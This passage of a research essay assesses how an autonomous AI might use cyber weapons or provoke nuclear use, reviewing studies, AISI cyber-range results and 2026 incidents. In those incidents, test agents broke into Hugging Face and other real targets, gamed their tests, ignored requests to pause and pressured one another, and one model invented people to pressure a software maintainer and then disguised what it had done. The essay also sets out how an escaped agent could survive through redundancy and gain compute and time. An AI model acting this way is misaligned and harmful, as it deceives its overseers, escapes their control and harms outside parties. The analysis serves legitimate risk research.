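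A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. It distinguishes between AI making each attack more likely to succeed, increasing the number of attacks, and letting attackers go after bigger or better-defended victims. In seven of the nine risk models, the AI systems of the time increased the estimated total risk, and no single factor accounted for most of the increase in all seven. But nine human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the scenarios. For the others, language models playing the part of experts produced the estimates, and one human checked for implausible values. The report advises against using its exact numbers to make decisions.

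### What a fair test would measure

Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that AI companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the risk itself. A fair test of how open a weapon system is to use by an AI would first state whether the AI is meant to operate the weapon, recruit people or help a willing attacker. It would then follow the attack through every necessary step, against defences like those in real use, and record where the attack failed.

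The test would also have to account for human help. If the testers supply a password, correct a mistake or carry out the physical work, the result shows little about what an AI could do alone. When an AI helps people, testers can compare their results with those of people doing the same task without AI. An AI acting on its own has no such baseline, so the testers would have to report how far it got, how long it took and whether anybody noticed. They would also need repeated runs to see whether failures had a common cause, and some estimate of how many real attempts an attacker could make before somebody stopped it.

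Nobody can safely or lawfully run the whole chain of steps for a weapon of mass destruction, so testers have to use simulations and harmless substitutes for some steps and ask experts to estimate others. In a small check on such estimates, Murray and colleagues gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to review, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. That is encouraging, but it was only one expert, in a field with many real attacks to learn from. Estimates for events that have rarely or never happened should have wider margins of error, and testers should publish the estimate for each step so that others can see which one the result depends on.

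## What could an AI gain from cyber weapons?

A cyber weapon is software that exploits flaws in other people's computers to steal from them or to disrupt or damage whatever the computers run. It requires less human help and equipment than a nuclear or biological weapon, so an AI acting alone would probably find it the easiest of the three to use. The benefit to the AI is harder to judge. Hackers have stolen enormous amounts of data and occasionally broken machinery, but many political scientists see little evidence that cyberattacks make governments offer concessions.

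### How a cyber weapon differs from a bomb

Anyone who has a cyber weapon, including a thief, can copy the program for almost nothing, whereas each bomb must be built separately. A government that builds a cyber weapon may therefore end up arming its enemies. Dubber and Lazar (2025) recount in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that after a group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, the tools spread quickly to criminals and other attackers.

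A cyber weapon also depends on flaws that the victim can repair. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) compares hacking to the older practice of planting spies in an institution to turn it against its own side. The attacker has to find a weakness in a system that other people designed, get in unnoticed, and stay unnoticed until the damage is done. Unlike a bomb, a cyber weapon can fail because the victim finds out about it. Maschmeyer writes in a piece for Lawfare that a victim who discovers a hacker in time can cancel the stolen credentials, repair the flaw and delete the malicious software. A routine update might also remove the flaw before anyone uses the weapon.

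Cyber weapons are a special case for an AI because it is software too. If it took over a data centre, it would gain somewhere to run. But it would also be attacking the networks and power supplies it depends on, and defenders could use software against it in return.

### Computing power, money and information

With more computing power, an AI could run faster or run more copies of itself. Copies on other people's machines would survive if its makers switched off the original. Ordinary office computers are poorly suited to this, because a large model needs specialised chips and a lot of memory. The AI would have to split itself across many weak machines or break into data centres, where the owners have good reason to watch for missing capacity.

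An AI could use cyber weapons to get money, which would let it hire people and rent computers openly. Turchin and Denkenberger point to ransomware, which locks a victim's data and demands payment. They imagine a virus that keeps its earnings in cryptocurrency and pays people to install it on more machines and write new features for it. The virus would not have to be very intelligent, because the people it paid would improve it. This is a thought experiment, but criminals already use ransomware and pay one another for malicious software.

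Stolen information could tell an AI what its rivals were building and who was looking for it. Theft also has an advantage over sabotage, which is that the victim may never find out. Dubber and Lazar list four cases, among them a 2024 theft from the telephone company AT&T, in which intruders moved hundreds of gigabytes without timely detection. Sandworm, a hacking group that belongs to Russian military intelligence, carried out several destructive attacks on Ukraine and then, on Maschmeyer's account, went back to pure espionage. (His study predates Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022.)

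Turchin and Denkenberger expect an ambitious AI to develop hacking more than its other abilities, mainly to hold back rival projects, perhaps by putting errors into their code. Such an attack could matter a great deal to the AI without killing anyone or even making the news.

### Sabotage and disruption

The best-known case of physical sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that attacked uranium-enrichment centrifuges at Natanz in Iran. Journalists and security researchers generally attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially confirmed this. It reportedly put about 1,000 centrifuges out of use, according to Chin, and may have delayed Iran's nuclear programme. Maschmeyer says the worm took five years to develop, but it still spread far beyond the plant, apparently by accident, and an antivirus firm in Belarus discovered it in 2010.

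Stuxnet showed that software alone can break machinery, but it took skilled people years of work, damaged machinery at only one site, and did not stop Iran from enriching uranium.

NotPetya, which Sandworm launched in June 2017, did much wider damage after only about six months of preparation. It reached its first victims through a popular Ukrainian accounting program and then spread by itself, destroying data as it went. It displayed a fake ransom demand, since no key existed to recover the data. An expert who worked on the recovery estimated that it disabled 500,000 computers in Ukraine. It also reached 65 countries, including Russia, where it hit the state-owned oil company Rosneft. Maschmeyer reports that it cost Ukraine about 0.5% of its gross domestic product that year. Investigators concluded that the hackers had underestimated how far it would spread.

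An AI in danger of being shut down could gain more from disruption than from destruction, because disruption would give it more time. In the earlier calculation with made-up numbers, a hidden plan lasting 24 months succeeded 18% of the time when the risk of shutdown was 6% a month. Halving that risk by confusing the people looking for the AI would raise the plan's chance of success to 39%. A conspicuous attack might instead increase the risk by convincing governments that they had a hostile AI to find. Victims may also recover quickly. When Sandworm attacked Ukraine's power grid in 2015, it also deleted data and flooded the power companies' phone lines to slow the repairs, but the companies restored supply within six hours.

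Cyber weapons could also give an AI influence over other weapons. MINT Lab reports an argument by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar that AI-enabled cyber operations could redirect military systems already in use, outside the lawful chain of command. An AI that did this could use physical force without building its own weapons, although it would still need people to fuel and repair the equipment. Interfering with nuclear systems would have the gravest consequences, but it presents many obstacles of its own.

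Turchin and Denkenberger think that a virus attacking civilian systems would not cause human extinction if it affected only one kind of target, such as self-driving cars or household devices. They worry more about a virus that could reach almost every computerised system, or about many viruses at once. Even then, they say, people might avoid a global catastrophe by switching off the most vulnerable systems, unless the attack came as a surprise.

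### Dubber and Lazar's argument

Dubber and Lazar think both AI safety researchers and military ethicists have neglected how cyber weapons could lead to catastrophe. Like Chin, they complain that safety researchers rarely explain how a superintelligence would do its damage. Military ethicists worry about armed robots, which soon run out of fuel and ammunition. Dubber and Lazar consider a single out-of-control robot closer to an industrial accident than to a catastrophe.

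They are concerned about what they call military AI cyber agents, fully autonomous systems that plan and carry out cyber operations. They argue that specialised AI tools could already complete, or nearly complete, every step in a standard seven-step model of a cyberattack except the last, in which the attacker decides how to use the access and acts. When they wrote, in 2025, there was no public evidence that anybody had deployed such an agent. They thought the main task left was to combine the tools reliably, which is far easier than building a superintelligence.

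That may understate the difficulty. An agent with a 90% chance of completing each of seven steps would complete all seven less than half the time. The tools Dubber and Lazar cite also come from separate projects, and nobody had tested them as a single system. Researchers can test the prediction by measuring how far an agent gets without help.

They expect states to build such agents and aim them at electricity, fuel and water, since threats to these services seem a promising way to coerce an enemy. A small country without nuclear weapons might also want a "cyber dead hand", a digital version of the "dead man" systems that some states have built for nuclear retaliation. Competition would push states to deploy the agents before testing them properly.

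If one escaped control, three features would make it hard to remove:

- **Self-replication.** The agent could copy itself to networks around the world, so seizing one machine would not stop it.
- **Distributed computing.** Different parts of the agent could run on different machines, which would leave no central computer to find.
- **Redundancy.** Several machines could hold the same part, and the agent could replace any that defenders cleaned.

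A simple model shows how much redundancy matters. Suppose the agent consists of 20 parts and needs at least one copy of each, and defenders find and clean a random 90% of the infected machines. If each part is on *r* machines, the chance that every part survives is (1 − 0.9^*r*)^20. That chance is practically nil with five machines per part (100 in all), but about 90% with 50 per part (1,000 in all).

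But a larger network, though harder to destroy, is easier to detect. If each machine independently has a 0.1% chance of exposing the agent, the chance of detection is about 10% with 100 machines and 63% with 1,000. Dubber and Lazar concede that a model spread over distant machines would also run slowly, because its parts would have to keep exchanging data over unreliable connections. They think well-resourced states could solve this engineering problem within a few years.

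They answer three objections. The first is that autonomous systems are too fragile. They reply that computer networks follow strict rules and are easier for a machine to interpret than a battlefield. NotPetya and WannaCry, another 2017 worm, together caused more than $14 billion in damage although neither could adapt to the conditions it encountered. The second objection is that such a large program would be noticed while copying itself. They respond by pointing to the thefts of data that went undetected. Finally, they doubt that a treaty would work, because states can hide cyber weapons easily and cannot show them to inspectors without making them useless.

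The reply about fragility is the least convincing. The two worms show that crude software can cause very expensive damage, but Dubber and Lazar define a catastrophe as something much worse, with the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami near the lower end. Neither worm had to run a large model on the machines it infected. Chin, who cites Dubber and Lazar's paper, notes that people do not usually regard cyber risks as catastrophic. MINT Lab's review strongly endorses the paper's argument, but Dubber and Lazar work at that lab. The review usefully adds that rules covering only the training of the most advanced models could miss an agent that somebody assembled from older ones.

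Dubber and Lazar recommend that governments keep such agents from leaking and never give them to proxy groups, and that researchers weigh the risks before publishing relevant models. They say defenders should develop tools that spot unusual copying, decoys that lure an agent into isolated machines, and ways to disable it there. They also advise operators of essential services to separate their networks, keep manual controls and store important records offline. Much of this is old advice that operators have neglected because of its cost. But the case for manual controls is strong, because Ukrainian engineers used them to restore power after attacks in 2015 and 2016.

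### Do cyberattacks force concessions?

Maschmeyer's work gives reason to doubt Dubber and Lazar's assumption that threats to infrastructure are a powerful means of coercion. He argues that hackers face a trade-off between speed, the intensity of the effects, and control over them. If they hurry, they make mistakes. If they attack more systems, they are more likely to be discovered or to hit unintended targets. If they want precision, they need time and usually have to settle for less damage. He tested the idea on five Russian operations against Ukraine.

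| Operation | Preparation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 2 months | Computers failed for some hours, and staff restored them from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | 230,000 people lost power for six hours |
| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Part of Kyiv lost power for 75 minutes |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Data destroyed on about 500,000 computers in Ukraine, with damage in 65 countries |
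| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | About 200 targets affected, most of them in Russia |

The clearest comparison is between NotPetya and BadRabbit, which used largely the same code. Sandworm spent twice as long on BadRabbit, made its damage reversible and stopped it from spreading automatically. This gave Sandworm the control it wanted, but the attack achieved almost nothing. Maschmeyer concedes that NotPetya shifted the balance of power in Russia's favour, but the United States responded with sanctions and criminal charges, and Ukraine continued to move towards the European Union.

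These attacks made poor threats for other reasons too. Some analysts read the power cuts as a warning to the United States and NATO, while others thought Russia was reminding Ukraine of its weakness. A government can hardly give in if it can't tell what the attacker wants. The attacker must also be able to stop the harm once the victim gives in, and nobody could stop NotPetya. The owner of a cyber dead hand would have to make the threat believable to deter anyone, but revealing how it worked would help opponents fix the flaws it relied on.

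Maschmeyer draws on earlier sceptical work such as Thomas Rid's *Cyber War Will Not Take Place* and Erik Gartzke's "The Myth of Cyberwar", both from 2013. He also cites Richard Harknett and Max Smeets, who disagree and think that cyber campaigns can change the balance of power without military force. Healey (2022) objected that judging cyber operations to be of limited use ignores several key factors. In his reply, Maschmeyer (2022) argued that cyber operations become less effective as the attacker's goals become more important and more urgent. If so, they would suit a young AI badly, because it would be in a hurry and have the most at stake.

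Five operations in one conflict, most of them by a single group, cannot settle the matter. The slowest, in 2016, failed partly because of a basic technical error, so some of what looks like a general pattern in cyber conflict may only reflect Sandworm's carelessness. Even if Maschmeyer were right about coercion, Dubber and Lazar's warning about loss of control would still hold, because a mistaken belief that such agents are useful would be enough for states to build them.

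### What a faster, tireless attacker would change

*Cyber Operations Aren’t Slow — Our Thinking Is* (Neslony, 2026) argues that the trade-off between speed, control and intensity comes from the way governments organise their hackers. Neslony, a retiring US Air Force officer with more than 20 years in offensive cyber operations, says that only a few dozen people in a US force of about 6,200 can build and alter tools during an operation. He claims these few consistently achieve all three together. He proposes to put their methods into AI agents that would take over slow work such as reconnaissance and leave the judgment to people.

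His evidence is personal experience, and his examples of urgent work, such as locating a hostage within 30 minutes, are far less destructive than an attack on a power grid. He still says that attacks on well-defended targets take months or years, and he calls cyber operations "rarely decisive" on their own. But he is probably right that a shortage of skilled labour causes much of the delay. Sandworm spent 14 months learning to operate the power equipment before the 2015 attack. An AI that could study the equipment day and night would need less time and might make fewer errors. An AI working for itself would also not have to wait for a commander's approval.

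Speed could also make temporary effects last, by letting an AI repeat its attacks more often. A six-hour power cut every two years is a nuisance, but one every day would leave people without electricity a quarter of the time. To keep that up, the AI would need a new way into the grid whenever defenders closed the old one. Defenders can also learn to recover faster. In 2016, Ukraine's engineers restored power in about a fifth of the time they had needed the year before, and switching to manual control left the hackers less to attack. Defenders could use AI to speed up repairs too.

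Control would improve less. An attacker with more time and intelligence could study a target better, but it would still see only part of a network that other people built and keep changing. Software that spreads by itself can also reach systems its maker never examined.

Coercion requires a clear demand and a believable promise, and working faster would not help an AI with either. But an AI may not need to coerce anyone. Maschmeyer judges cyber operations by whether they advanced a state's political goals or shifted the balance of power. An AI that wanted more copies of itself, some money and a few more months undisturbed would not need a government to concede anything, so the failures in Ukraine are weak evidence about its chances.

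## How far can today's AI systems carry out cyberattacks on their own?

By December 2026, the most capable AI models could take over a small but carefully protected simulated company network without human help. In tests earlier that year, AI agents broke into several real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Public evidence does not yet show whether these systems could get past an alert security team, let alone a prepared military.

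### The 32-step range

Dubber and Lazar thought in 2025 that anyone building an autonomous hacker mainly had to combine existing tools reliably. A cyber range, a simulated computer network for testing attack and defence, can measure progress on this because one agent has to carry out the whole attack. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has a range called "The Last Ones", in which taking over a company's network requires 32 steps and, AISI estimates, would take people 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 this model, made by the US company Anthropic, became the first to finish the range. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model.

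In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished six of ten attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three of ten. If all 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to be about 96% reliable at each step to finish 30% of the time, and about 98% reliable to finish 60% of the time. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the success rate. The gap could also be due to chance, because with only ten attempts each, two models with the same 45% success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

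The later version also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in three of ten attempts. This range includes computers like those that run physical equipment. The earlier version had failed there, but it got stuck on the ordinary office systems, so its failure was weak evidence of how skilled it was with industrial ones.

In both ranges, the attacker starts with access to the network, there are no active defenders, and models are not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks.

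AISI also estimates how long a task the models can handle. It takes a set of narrower hacking tasks, estimates how long each would take a human expert, and finds the length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older Anthropic model, that was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had revised the estimate to every 4.7 months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded both trends, and that it was unclear whether they had started a faster trend.

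The tests had become too easy to give a clear answer. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI had timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and estimated the times for the rest. However, the 4.7-month figure stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. AISI limits how much text a model may process on each task, which keeps the results comparable over time but understates what the newest models can do.

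### Zero Energy and the Critical level

AISI then spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the US security company SpecterOps. The range simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research and keeps its research systems separate from its office systems. It has much stronger protections than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for the attacker to find. AISI published the first results on 1 December 2026.

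| Range | Model | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

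Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth GPT-6 Astra run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that his team had expected the range to remain unsolved for much longer, according to Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The five hours in the headline is presumably the time of the fastest run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At $168 each, 100 attempts would cost $16,800. For an attacker who could afford that, getting caught would be a bigger concern than the price of another attempt.

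A model that succeeded only 78% of the time would still succeed in all twelve runs about once in every 20 series of twelve, so a perfect record does not show that a model will always succeed. All the runs also took place on one simulated network. If the successes depended on the same gap in its defences, all 23 would provide little evidence of how many other networks the models could enter.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI was responding to alarms. One standard Windows protection was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A configuration error also let the models reach internal systems from the start, although they had no login credentials. Other conditions made the test harder. The models had no internet access, and AISI thinks better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide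 could improve the results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's view that the findings are "a floor, not a ceiling". That is a reasonable judgment of the models' skill, but it doesn't mean they would do as well against people trying to stop them.

In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) says the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. But he thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

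The security company Irregular separately tested GPT-6 Astra and concluded in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Its average success rate at finding and exploiting flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that involved evading detection, it scored 52%, compared with 51% for the older model. In Maschmeyer's account, hackers must stay unnoticed until the damage is done, so evasion, which barely improved, may be the skill that matters most against a prepared opponent.

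In September 2026, OpenAI designated GPT-6 Astra as its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, and it discusses the safeguards in *Path to Astra*. Under OpenAI's definition, a model is Critical if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, critical real-world systems and develop working attacks on them, without human intervention. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. OpenAI had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at High.

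AISI's researchers said the Zero Energy results supported the Critical rating for both Astra models. Irregular's conclusion seems to conflict with this, but much depends on what counts as hardened. Zero Energy had strong technical protections but no human defenders. The second part of OpenAI's definition also does not require success against a real organisation. The rating describes what a model can do, so it would stay the same even if safeguards prevented every user from using that capability.

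Some sceptics think AI companies exaggerate their models' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that they observed GPT-5.5 matching Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. This is good reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was unique, but it also means that two companies had models with this level of skill.

### An espionage campaign with people in charge

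The best-known deliberate use of an AI agent by attackers came before all these tests. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decision points in each operation.

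The percentages can mislead, because choosing the targets and deciding when to go further, which people did, may have been the hardest part. A human operator also had to catch the AI's mistakes, such as claiming to have found login details that did not work. Some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail for them to check its account.

If Anthropic identified the group correctly, this was a state using AI for its own ends, well short of war. It is good evidence that AI can save a willing attacker a great deal of labour, but almost no evidence about whether an AI would start such a campaign itself. The Jakarta Post mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These are also almost no evidence on that question, since "AI-assisted" can describe anything from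 drafting an email to running the whole operation.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents being tested by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any person choosing the target. The test, called ExploitGym, requires agents to exploit a piece of software to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards, and it intended each agent to work alone and without internet access. The agents got around both restrictions, and some of them targeted Hugging Face to look for material that would help them pass.

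According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, gained full control of one, and obtained login credentials and a limited amount of private data. Most of the agents behind the break-in were copies of an unreleased research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents then gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not trace it to its own agents until 20 July.

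OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July. About 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board that week. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. METR found more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack, according to a summary in UNDEF's *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*.

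The attack continued for days after that because the agents misjudged how OpenAI would mark the test. Most already had the right answer. Some had read the published version of the test, which also checks whether an agent found the answer by the intended method, and they tried to fool this check. OpenAI's internal version did not include the check, so the effort did not improve their scores.

OpenAI thinks several causes combined to produce the incident. Training had rewarded some complicated forms of cheating, and the agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had not been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident, yet these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. Agents also adopted goals from one another. One agent recognised that running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems would be wrong and paused, but another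 told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and sometimes waited for one another, but they also ignored requests to pause and got in each other's way. At least one decided that the activity was malicious and stayed out of it. Early in July, OpenAI's security team rebuilt the system that held the message board, which wiped the board, though no one in charge understood its significance. The agents made a new one within days.

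That resembles the resilience Dubber and Lazar feared, but OpenAI was running the agents itself and could stop them by ending the test once it knew what they were doing. The agents lasted as long as they did largely because few people were looking. Another OpenAI team had noticed activity on the message board in late May, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such warnings. An AI that a government was already hunting could not rely on being overlooked in this way.

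The investigation also had limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The report reproduces METR's statement that, except where noted, OpenAI removed no information important to the conclusions. Commenters on the forum LessWrong objected that the investigators could not question the main model and had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 models to read the records. GPT-5.6 Sol had played a small part in the attack. One of the models reading the records described an agent's deceptive action without making clear that it was deceptive, and the investigators noticed only because they checked.

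### Attacks on real targets in other tests

Unlike the Hugging Face agents, the model in Anthropic's incidents did not have to find its own way onto the internet. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July 2026 and later found a fourth, from January. All four came from cybersecurity exercises built by the same outside partner. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but the testers had left it connected through a misconfiguration.

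In one exercise, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An unreleased research model broke into unrelated accounts, then stopped after identifying them as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third-party systems after being unable to abandon its task.

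Anthropic at first attributed most of this to operational failure, because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It later decided this was too generous. When its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident, with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model kept attacking and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as biased reasoning combined with recklessness. The research model's decision to stop may also have been luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

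AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 test runs of seven models, for which AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards. In ten of those runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (3%). These rates are rough because some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online, so the runs were not independent.

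In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though it says several attempts nearly succeeded. Its security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the activity began, and ended all the runs within an hour. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe the exercise had no legitimate solution, but agents also broke the rules in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI cannot say for certain when the agent understood that its actions were real.

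### Were the agents seeking power?

These incidents are the closest thing so far to a real-world test of instrumental convergence, the prediction that agents with ordinary goals will seek resources as a means to those goals. The result is mixed. Some of the Hugging Face agents stopped working on their own tasks and, without being asked, began collecting access and credentials that might be useful to the group. This fits the prediction and is evidence that such behaviour happens in practice.

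But the agents sought these things to pass a test. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Anthropic found no sign in its four incidents that the models had goals beyond their tasks or tried to escape oversight. The incidents support the second of Thorstad's three claims in a small way, since some agents pursued useful means that nobody had offered them. They provide little support for the third, that agents would pursue such means far enough to disempower humanity.

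The evidence on concealment is less reassuring, because an agent can evidently come to deceive people while pursuing a narrow task, without any wider ambition. In AISI's incident, when somebody publicly questioned the malicious code, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity, all while still trying to solve the exercise. By contrast, METR's investigators found that the Hugging Face agents rarely seemed motivated to avoid detection by people, and Anthropic says its models never tried to hide what they had done.

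All these agents were also in hacking exercises, often with their safeguards off, so they are a poor sample of AI systems in general. Newer models may behave better or worse. In a simulation based on the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models took harmful actions in about 30% of runs. But AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

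A commercial website and a volunteer software project are very different targets from an armed force that expects to be attacked. None of these incidents tested whether an AI could get into a closed military network, keep its access during a crisis and produce a particular effect on command.

### Does attack or defence gain more?

Software owners can use the same AI capabilities as attackers to find flaws first. Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws, some decades old. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*, the company then set up Project Glasswing to let technology companies use the model to find and repair flaws in their own products. AISI also spent two weeks using several models to search a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real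 problems.

Software owners have advantages over attackers. They can inspect their own code before releasing it and search for flaws without having to hide, and one repair can protect everybody who installs it. But attackers need only one flaw, while owners must check that a repair doesn't break anything and then persuade customers to install it. Some old equipment cannot take repairs. The NCSC now wants organisations to fix flaws within hours instead of days, and to take systems offline if nobody can scan, repair or monitor them.

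Much also depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and the defender's AI finds and repairs 90. If the attacker's AI also finds 90% of them, but independently, it will find about nine of the ten that remain. If it misses the same flaws as the defender's AI, it will find none. Real cases probably fall somewhere in between, and the number of repaired flaws doesn't show where.

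AISI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision, were four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks. Suppose, for illustration, that defenders release a repair for a flaw at the start of that period, and that 30% of the remaining vulnerable machines receive it each month. About 24% would still be vulnerable after four months and 8% after seven. On a popular product, even 8% could be a great many machines. A published repair can also alert attackers to the flaw, so they may not need to wait for a better model.

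Defenders have a head start because companies decide who may use their newest models, and so far they have favoured people who fix software. An AI acting for itself could remove that head start, because when the newest model is the attacker, defenders may have only older ones. Hugging Face was in roughly that position in July, when most of the agents that broke in were copies of a model OpenAI had never released.

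## By what routes could an AI bring about the use of nuclear weapons?

An AI that can break into a company's network is far from controlling a nuclear weapon, because soldiers guard these weapons and much of the equipment that controls them is separate from other networks. But an AI might not need to control a weapon if it could lead a government to use one, perhaps through a false warning, bad advice, a forgery or a crisis between two states. A government might also give an AI authority over its weapons.

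All these routes pass through nuclear command and control, which consists of the people, procedures, sensors and communications that a state uses to monitor its nuclear weapons and to order or prevent their use. In *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) include radar operators and intelligence analysts in this system, along with the leader and the launch crews. Arrangements differ between countries. Britain, for example, has nuclear weapons only at sea, and its nuclear command system does not support conventional operations.

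### How a launch decision is reached

In a state that watches for missile attacks, as the United States and Russia do, the process runs roughly like this:

1. Satellites detect the heat of missile launches, and radars track the missiles.
2. Officers compare the readings, judge whether the attack is real and decide what to report.
3. The leader hears the report and the advice, then chooses to retaliate at once, wait or do nothing.
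4. The leader proves his or her identity, and commanders send out an order with codes.
5. Crews check that the codes are genuine and carry out the order. Normally at least two people have to act together.

A leader who decided to strike first would need no warning, but the order would still go through the last two steps.

Codes, locks on the weapons and two-person rules guard against a launch that the leader has not ordered. They offer no protection if the leader orders one by mistake, because that order is genuine. Only the officers who assess a warning, the advisers who explain it and the leader's own doubts can prevent that. In *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Foreign Affairs, 2025), Erin Dumbacher points out that US law doesn't require the president to consult anybody. She writes that officials would try to confirm a warning using secret and public sources, including satellite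 data, foreign leaders' recent statements and social media.

They might have very little time. Early in the Cold War, when the threat came from bombers, the president could expect an hour or more of warning, according to Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*. Either side could also recall its bombers, but ballistic missiles cannot be recalled. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that the warning satellites the United States introduced around 1970 gave 25 to 30 minutes' notice, while an older radar system gave only three to seven minutes for missiles from submarines near the coast. Assessing the warning and sending the order use up part of that time. In 1979, the president's national security adviser estimated that the president would have three to seven minutes to decide.

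The shortage of time comes partly from policy. US and Russian forces are ready to launch on warning, while the enemy's missiles are still in the air, but Dumbacher notes that the president may also wait until they land. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, John Shanahan, a retired general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, adds that leaders in other situations could have days or weeks to think. An AI trying to cause a mistaken launch would have its best chance when officials had no time to check what they saw.

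### A machine with authority to launch

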